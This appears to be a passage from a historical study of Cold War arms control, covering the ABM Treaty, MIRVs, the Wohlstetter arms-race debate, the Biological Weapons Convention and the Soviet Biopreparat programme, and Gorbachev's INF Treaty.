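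In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributed the size of the missile force largely to bargaining among the White House, the Air Force and Congress. Better information may still have helped McNamara resist the largest demands. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, reports that the head of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number built.

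Alsop defended the build-up as insurance. By his account, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and he thought no government should accept a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. This is a good argument for protecting the force. In 1961 almost all American nuclear weapons were at fixed bases that a few bombs could destroy, as McNamara told the allies in History in Pieces' *McNamara Report NATO* (1963), so putting missiles in submarines and underground silos made sense even without a gap. But Alsop's argument doesn't explain why the country needed 1,000 Minuteman missiles once the photographs showed so few Soviet ones.

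### McNamara's argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. American intelligence also saw a second, larger network near Leningrad that might be able to stop missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted an American system.

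McNamara thought a nationwide defence would make neither country safer. American security depended on what he called assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack. To be sure of that ability, he said, planners had to assume the worst plausible case. Soviet planners presumably did the same, so they would have to add enough missiles to overcome an American defence.

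Inside the government, McNamara supported the argument with casualty estimates. If the United States built a $10 billion ABM system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. McNamara argued that Soviet planners could not accept this and would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to enlarge both its defences and its offensive forces. He expected this cycle to last two decades, at enormous cost to both sides.

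In Jervis's terms, defending cities looks harmless but makes the rival less safe, because the rival relies on being able to strike back. McNamara also believed that offensive missiles cost less than the defences needed to stop them. If so, the side building defences would spend more than its rival and be no better protected.

McNamara made the case publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, calling the process an "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a small ABM system against China, which had no ICBMs. President Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to approve some kind of defence before the 1968 election. According to Rostow's memorandum to Johnson (1967), the system would also give Minuteman silos significant protection from a Soviet attack. An expert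 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, justified the system differently in Time's *The Missing Card*, as a card to play in negotiations.

### From Glassboro to the 1972 treaty

Johnson and McNamara had tried the argument on Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. According to the American record, Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* (1967), Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was shocked that McNamara had compared the costs of attack and defence, and called this a commercial approach. The Americans assured him that talks would cover offensive weapons too. Kosygin then said that discussing arms budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued. Johnson kept asking for a time and place to begin talks, but Kosygin didn't give him one.

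The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to wait. It had about 570 ICBMs in mid-1967, a little over half the American number, and a freeze would have kept it behind. When talks began in November 1969, it had nearly caught up. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, thought near-equality would make it easier to limit arms, according to Time's *Another Missile Gap*.

Near-equality doesn't explain why the Soviet government changed its mind about defences in particular. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives scientists much of the credit. In 1964 the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against ABM systems at a Pugwash conference, one of a series where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control. Most of their Soviet colleagues rejected the argument at first, but several were later persuaded and made the same case at home.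 In July 1967 Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer, wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American offer of a moratorium.

Soviet leaders could also see that the Moscow system worked poorly and that the United States was preparing a more advanced one. Fear of losing a race in defences might have persuaded them to accept a ban even without the scientists. The available evidence doesn't show which mattered more, though the scientists had at least given officials a reason to regard a ban as good for both sides.

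American officials had their own fears about an ABM race. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system President Richard Nixon had proposed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared to help officials defend the agreements, warned that an ABM race might lack political support at home and that the Soviet Union already had both defensive and offensive missiles in full production. Each government therefore had reason to think it might do badly in a race.

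Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned both sides from defending their whole country against ballistic missiles. Each could have two sites, one near its capital and one near an ICBM field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and restricted where each side could put large radars. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests".

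Each side monitored the other's compliance from outside its territory, mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own activities from them. This avoided the dispute over foreign inspectors that had troubled the talks of 1946. Monitoring from outside suited missile defences because a nationwide system needs huge radars that take years to build, so each side would have plenty of warning if the other cheated. A joint commission dealt with complaints. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989.

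### Multiple warheads

A separate five-year agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers on each side but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In August 1968, the United States had begun testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets.

MIRVs give each side a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 800 and leaves its victim with 200 while it has none. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys 960 and still has 333 missiles, against its victim's 40. (These figures are illustrative.)

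The Pentagon had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, which it expected to be vast. Paul Nitze, McNamara's former deputy, recalled in his comment on Wohlstetter that one forecast had predicted 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identifiable short-range ones. The United States kept installing MIRVs even after the ABM Treaty ruled out a large Soviet defence.

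In April 1970 each government proposed a MIRV ban that favoured itself. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused. This would have preserved the American lead, since the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither proposal made much progress.

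Verification was difficult because a satellite can count silos but can't see how many warheads each missile carries. But each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance, so a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), agreed in 1968 or early 1969 before the American programme was finished, might have worked without inspectors. Senator Edward Brooke proposed a moratorium on tests in 1969, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment. Nixon still deployed the first MIRVs that June. By the standard used in the earlier cases, this was an option leaders turned down.

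| | Before MIRVs | After MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: land and submarine missiles** | 1,710 missiles, about 1,700 warheads (1970) | 1,710 missiles, about 7,300 warheads (late 1970s) |
| **Soviet Union: land missiles only** | about 1,500 missiles, about 1,500 warheads (1972) | about 1,400 missiles, about 6,400 warheads (mid-1980s) |

The count treats a cluster of warheads that all fall on one target as a single warhead. American officials had foreseen the Soviet increase. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* conceded that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs, while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers. MIRVs offset the Soviet advantage in missile numbers for a few years, but American ICBMs became more vulnerable once Soviet missiles had MIRVs too. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said he wished he had thought harder about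 this in 1969 and 1970.

Missile defences were easier to limit than MIRVs, partly because neither country had much of a defence to give up. The United States was years ahead in MIRVs and would not surrender its lead, and the Soviet Union would not agree to stay behind.

### Wohlstetter's objection

By the early 1970s many critics of the US build-up believed that the United States regularly exaggerated Soviet plans and that this drove the arms race. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested this belief on 51 forecasts of Soviet forces that defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1971. He compared the high and low figures in each forecast with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed.

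| Forecasts of | Number | Midpoint too high | Top figure too high | Average midpoint as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICBMs** | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| **Submarine missiles** | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| **Heavy bombers** | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| **Medium bombers** | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

Even deliberately cautious forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers were sometimes too low. In one draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara raised the intelligence agencies' forecast for fiscal year 1968 from at most 582 launchers to between 600 and 700. By October 1967 the Soviet Union already had 720.

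In his second article, Wohlstetter examined American spending. In 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from peaks of more than $19 billion around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974, a decline of about 8 per cent a year after 1961. The total explosive power of American weapons also fell. Soviet spending rose steadily over the same period. Wohlstetter thought it absurd to call this a race, since the two sides were moving in opposite directions.

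He also questioned the logic of action and reaction, arguing that overestimating a threat can lead to restraint and underestimating it can lead to a build-up. A government that expects a large threat may decide that answering it is hopeless, as McNamara did when he rejected a full defence against Soviet missiles. If it expects a small threat, it may spend heavily because success looks cheap. In the 1950s the United States built huge air defences partly because planners underestimated how soon missiles would make them obsolete.

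Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man in a reply printed with his second article, saying that few analysts thought the United States always overestimated. They also said he had counted the wrong things. They argued that officials had exaggerated how soon Soviet missiles would have MIRVs and high accuracy, how large Soviet defences would be, and how soon China would have ICBMs, and had used these forecasts to justify American MIRVs and ABM systems. Nitze agreed that the exaggerated ABM forecasts had encouraged American MIRVs, but added that the prospect of those MIRVs had helped persuade the Soviet Union to cancel the defences they were meant to defeat.

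Paul Warnke, a former Defense Department official, replied in 1975 that the two countries were like "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other's weapons to no purpose. He proposed that the United States suspend some programmes and see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. His grandson recounts this proposal in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019) and portrays Wohlstetter as an opponent of restraint. Gregory Jones, who had worked on Wohlstetter's figures, objected in *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (Arms Control Today, 2019) that Wohlstetter had favoured reducing both sides to equal, lower totals.

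Wohlstetter's figures rule out the simplest version of action and reaction, in which fear keeps pushing up spending on both sides, as in Richardson's unstable equations. His critics were right that particular weapons, such as the MIRV, could still be responses to particular forecasts. American budgets fell partly because the country had finished buying its missiles and was retiring expensive bombers and air defences, so lower spending doesn't show that it had stopped competing. His forecasts also show only what Americans expected, not how far the Soviet build-up after 1965 was a delayed response to the American one of 1961 to 1967.

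### The American withdrawal

The ABM Treaty survived Ronald Reagan's plan for a nationwide missile defence and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the country needed protection from attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the US withdrawal, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

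In 1972 the American and Soviet governments each feared what the other might build. By 2001 Russia's economy was about 3 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates, and American leaders no longer worried about losing a race in defences. That made it easier for Bush to leave the treaty but did not force him to. Bill Clinton, facing much the same imbalance, had tried to amend the treaty and then left the decision on deployment to his successor.

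An unequal agreement can suit both sides for years, as the Washington naval treaty did, but the weaker side can do little to hold the stronger to it once the stronger no longer fears the competition. Russia could still respond with offensive weapons, because getting past a missile defence costs far less than building one. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty.

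## The renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

About six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty limiting missile defences, their governments signed a convention banning biological weapons, which spread germs or the poisons that living things produce. The United States had already given up these weapons unilaterally. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Satellites could not distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and the convention did not provide for inspectors.

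### Nixon's decision

The United States had run an offensive biological programme since 1943. By the late 1960s chemical weapons were causing it political trouble. Thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas test in Utah in 1968, and other countries objected to American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. According to document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped two separate programmes together. Separating them made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

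The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, found that the review had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" to start from. Nixon wrote in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents) that nobody had reviewed the subject for more than 15 years.

Many officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they can't stop an attack already under way. Sunlight kills many of them, and a change of wind can carry them to the wrong people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability as a deterrent, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for that. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

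The weapons did have some military value. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect people across large areas. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the programme just as it came to fruition after 25 years.

If the weapons did work, the United States had another reason to give them up. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, but many could afford biological weapons, and they would learn how to use them from American research. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, pressed this argument on the administration. The United States already had a large lead in expensive weapons, so it had little to gain by developing a cheap substitute that weaker enemies could copy.

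Any American president had reason to think this way, since the country's nuclear strength didn't depend on who was in office. But Kennedy and Johnson had been in much the same position, and the programme had grown under them. American power meant the country could safely renounce biological weapons, but it took Laird's request and Nixon's decision to make that happen.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon presented the decision as a disarmament initiative (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) formally ordered the United States to renounce all biological warfare, including the use of germs that only incapacitate, and to dispose of its biological weapons. The country would keep chemical weapons to deter others from using theirs. Biological research could continue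 for defence, including work on the "offensive aspects" needed to determine what defences the country required. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that organisms make. The decision seems to have mattered little to Nixon and Kissinger, as the National Security Archive notes that neither mentioned it in his memoirs.

### A treaty that nobody could check

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Britain, which had given up its own programme, proposed banning possession too. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

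The 1972 convention bars countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bars them from having weapons designed to deliver them. The same fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, so compliance often depends on what a government intends to do with the product. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons partly because of a similar problem. The convention was nonetheless a simple ban, with no provision for inspectors.

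Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Even the British draft had relied mainly on investigating complaints, not on routine inspection. Under the final text, a country that suspected a violation could consult the other party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

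The United States could accept these weak terms because it had already renounced biological weapons. A treaty might restrain other countries and would require the United States to give up nothing more. American officials were therefore less demanding about verification than they were over nuclear weapons, which they thought their security depended on.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion in about 1971. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the end of 1971. So the Soviet government had probably decided to break the convention before signing it.

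Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. The armed forces and the ministries of health and agriculture ran other sites.

Estimates of the programme's size differ. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 under civilian cover. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly puts the staff at 65,000, citing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories. The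 higher figure includes support staff, and both depend on how one counts institutes that also did civilian work. About half of Biopreparat's own staff developed new weapons, and the rest worked on cures and antidotes.

The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants ready to make thousands of tons of germs and toxins within a year if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents for use in weapons, though its stockpile still contained no genetically engineered germs.

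In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but they had no right to inspect the plant, and independent scientists disagreed about the cause. Meselson at first found the meat story plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992, and their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

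Western governments learned how big the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he denied its existence to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He promised to end the programme but left the officials who had run it in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but it then obstructed the talks on access until they ended in 1996. As of 2014, outsiders still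 couldn't inspect the three main laboratories.

### Why American restraint was not matched

By the late 1960s, the Soviet biological weapons programme had produced few advances for years, and senior officers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. According to Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist quoted by Zilinskas, the military command considered shutting it down. Much the same argument persuaded the American government to give up its own biological weapons.

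Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did most to change the outcome. Ovchinnikov, a talented chemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology, which had suffered for decades because Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov saw military work as the way to get money. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Smirnov, his ally, ran the existing programme and needed a reason to keep it.

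Few people in the Soviet government could challenge them. Brezhnev left most military matters to the defence ministry, and its General Staff both assessed threats and proposed the weapons to meet them. Secrecy kept most other officials from knowing that the biological programme existed.

Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could point to real dangers. American biology was far ahead of Soviet biology, and a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had ordered preparations in response to an American chemical and biological programme that appeared extensive and did exist at the time. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and many of the former weapons scientists named China as the likely target. A different Soviet leadership might well have paid for defensive research and new laboratories. But these pressures don't explain why the Soviet Union needed thousands of tons of germs when it already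 had a large nuclear arsenal.

Many Soviet officials also didn't believe that the United States had stopped its offensive work. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told Soviet scientists that the work continued, usually claiming that the Pentagon had moved it to universities and companies. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Americans could prove that a building had been converted, but not that they had no secret laboratory elsewhere.

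Nixon's renunciation was also weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than it seemed, because American officials had said that biological weapons were of little use, and even a hostile government will give up weapons it considers useless. The CIA also kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon ordered their destruction. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, examined the matter in 1975.

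American deception further weakened the signal. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

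The deception overlapped with the Soviet decision, but historians can't say how much it mattered. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The book also said the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The two judgements are compatible if false reports encouraged more anthrax work in a programme that was going to grow anyway. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but those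 papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

Soviet disbelief is a less convincing explanation for the later years of the Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme between 1971 and 1992, and Zilinskas thinks its most senior officers knew that the United States had stopped. Yet the Soviet programme continued for two decades. People whose careers depended on the American threat had little reason to report that it had gone.

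Soviet leaders also risked little by cheating. They could hide the work in ordinary medical and agricultural institutes, and even an outbreak that killed dozens of people near a large city did not expose them. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union had to "string along with the capitalists" to get their credits and technology while it kept arming. Brezhnev was answering critics of better relations with the West, so he may have exaggerated his hostility. But if he meant it, the Soviet Union was the kind of state that is more likely to cheat when other states reassure it.

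### The cost to American security

The Soviet Union exploited a promise that nobody could check, which is a reason not to rely on such promises. The convention also failed to deter some other countries. Iraq, for instance, signed it in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s.

It is less clear that stopping left the United States much worse off. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons consisted of sprays and small bombs carried by aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put germs in intercontinental missiles. The danger was greater for American allies and troops in Europe, and Zilinskas judged that every NATO country was poorly prepared for a biological attack.

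To protect themselves from Soviet anthrax, those troops needed vaccines, masks and detectors, which Nixon's order allowed. An American offensive programme could have helped them only by deterring an attack, and a government willing to risk American nuclear retaliation would probably not have been deterred by biological weapons. Nobody can test this, since the two countries never went to war.

Continuing the American programme might even have helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg writes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. The Pentagon had also published technical details of its small germ bombs, which Soviet designers apparently copied.

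The United States did not restart its offensive programme after Sverdlovsk, or after Pasechnik confirmed the violation. In terms of the payoff tables, it preferred restraint even when its rival competed, so its situation was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Its nuclear weapons made that preference reasonable, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and chose to keep its biological weapons.

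## The end of the Soviet-American arms race, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Within seven years the country had admitted foreign inspectors, scrapped a class of missiles, given up control of its allies in Eastern Europe and ceased to exist. His two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had also faced President Ronald Reagan but conceded very little. This is the closest the Cold War came to a case in which the Soviet leader changed while the pressures on him stayed the same.

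### A superpower falling behind

Soviet economic growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the later 1970s. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, according to CIA figures that Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, consider too generous to the Soviet Union. Britain's growth had lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, enough to alarm British politicians. The Soviet Union also started from further behind. Relative to the American economy, its economy peaked at 57 per cent in 1970, and many economists think even that figure is much too high.

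Nobody knew exactly what share of the Soviet economy went to the military, because prices meant little and the budget was secret. Brooks and Wohlforth collected several estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Military share |
|---|---|
| **CIA, for 1980** | 15 per cent of national output |
| **Clifford Gaddy, an economist, from the share of workers in defence** | 20 per cent of national output |
| **Gorbachev** | 20 per cent of national output |
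| **Yegor Ligachev, a conservative Politburo member** | 18 per cent of national income, a narrower measure that left out most services |
| **Oleg Baklanov, party secretary for the defence industry** | under 12 per cent of output, later perhaps 15 |

The United States spent about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s, so even Baklanov's lower figure implies a burden twice as heavy.

Technology worried Soviet officers as much as money did. They expected the next generation of American weapons to depend on microelectronics, and in 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers while American ones made nearly 8.7 million. Four fifths of Soviet spending on science already went to the military, which left little to divert to weapons research. Western companies were also sharing the rising cost of research with foreign partners, which the Soviet Union lacked.

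Andropov, who took over in November 1982, and Chernenko, who succeeded him in February 1984, knew about most of this. Politburo transcripts from their years are full of worry about relative decline. Yet Andropov's negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe. Chernenko agreed to further talks in January 1985 without offering much.

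But the comparison between Gorbachev and his predecessors Andropov and Chernenko is imperfect. Both men were ill for much of their short time in office, and both had died before the price of oil, the country's main export to the West, fell by about half in 1986. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko also restrained the growth of military spending, and in 1980 and 1981 Soviet leaders privately ruled out sending troops to crush the opposition in Poland. Gorbachev, by contrast, spent more on the competition in his first two years, even as he proposed ending it. He planned higher military spending for 1986 to 1990, stepped up the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in poorer countries.

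### From the test moratorium to Reykjavik

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, according to an article in Physics Today. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and then announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based missile defence.

Reagan's tone changed before Gorbachev took power. In November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests shared by ordinary Russians and Americans. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), treats this speech as the start of a new policy. Few leaders in the earlier cases saw so clearly that a rival might be afraid of them. But Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor,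 did little in response to the friendlier tone. Reagan was still building missiles and funding SDI, so Soviet officials had no strong reason to believe him.

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, whatever the United States did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this his first initiative to end the nuclear arms race. The Reagan administration refused to join, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Moscow therefore gave up little in the first months of the moratorium, but it gave up more as Gorbachev kept extending it until February 1987, through more than 20 American tests.

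In 1986 Gorbachev's government also let American scientists set up instruments near its test site in Kazakhstan to detect explosions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the 1963 test ban treaty had left out underground tests because Moscow would not accept up to five American inspections a year. A government planning to test in secret would have had good reason to refuse the instruments, so allowing them revealed more about Soviet intentions than the announcement did.

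In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Any government could have made this offer, whatever its aims, and many American officials dismissed it as propaganda. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Reagan intensely disliked nuclear weapons and welcomed the proposal. That September Gorbachev wrote to him asking for a quick private meeting. A week before they met, he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it".

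At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed halving their long-range weapons, removing medium-range missiles from Europe and eventually eliminating nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan later described the Soviet package as an attempt to kill SDI.

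The quarrel over SDI was a security dilemma of the kind McNamara had described in 1967. Reagan saw SDI as a shield and offered to share it, but Gorbachev saw it as a threat to his ability to strike back. The National Security Archive concludes that a deal would have needed trust that neither side had yet developed. It would also have needed a different president, or a change of mind by Reagan. Several of his advisers valued SDI mainly as something to trade for deep cuts in Soviet missiles, but he refused to trade it.

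### The INF Treaty

The two sides had room for a smaller bargain over medium-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded with American missiles, which began arriving in 1983. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that neither side have any missiles of this kind. Moscow rejected this "zero option" because it then had hundreds of them and the United States had none in Europe.

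After Reykjavik, the Soviet offer on intermediate-range missiles was still tied to SDI. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow forum for dropping the link, since missiles were cheaper than defences against them. The minutes of the Politburo's discussion on 26 February, the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, record Andrei Gromyko suggesting that they take the SS-20s out of the package, though he called this a step backwards. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet reply to Baruch in 1946, was not considered a reformer. Two days later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty, and by 4 March the Americans had presented a draft, according to the CIA. The remaining obstacle was NATO, whose foreign ministers approved the plan that summer, as the Office of the Historian's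 *Milestones* notes.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Moscow also gave up the Oka, a new missile, although Soviet engineers said it flew only 400 kilometres. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American Secretary of State that the Soviet Union had made "such a lopsided deal" because it was in trouble.

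For the first time, each side could visit the other's missile bases at short notice, watch the missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent team at the gate of one factory. Soviet governments had resisted such inspections since the 1940s, but the National Security Archive (2019) found that most of the proposals for still more intrusive ones now came from the Soviet side. American officials scaled back their own plan for inspections anywhere at any time once they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States.

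An aggressive state would have been reluctant to scrap twice as many missiles as its rival and let foreigners check, so the treaty meets Kydd's test for a costly signal. But Soviet intercontinental missiles could still hit every target in Western Europe, and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme continued while inspectors counted SS-20s. Nixon and Kissinger worried publicly that the treaty would weaken NATO, but Reagan was persuaded. When a reporter in Red Square asked him in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about another era.

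### Troop cuts and START

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

This was a costly signal mainly because of which forces he cut. A country that can't afford its army may reduce it whether its aims are peaceful or not, so cutting the half-million men proved little about his intentions. NATO expected the tank divisions to lead a surprise attack, and withdrawing them made one harder. Gorbachev knew the total cut was modest. When the Politburo considered publishing the true military burden to quiet critics at home, he objected that people would then find the cuts absurdly small.

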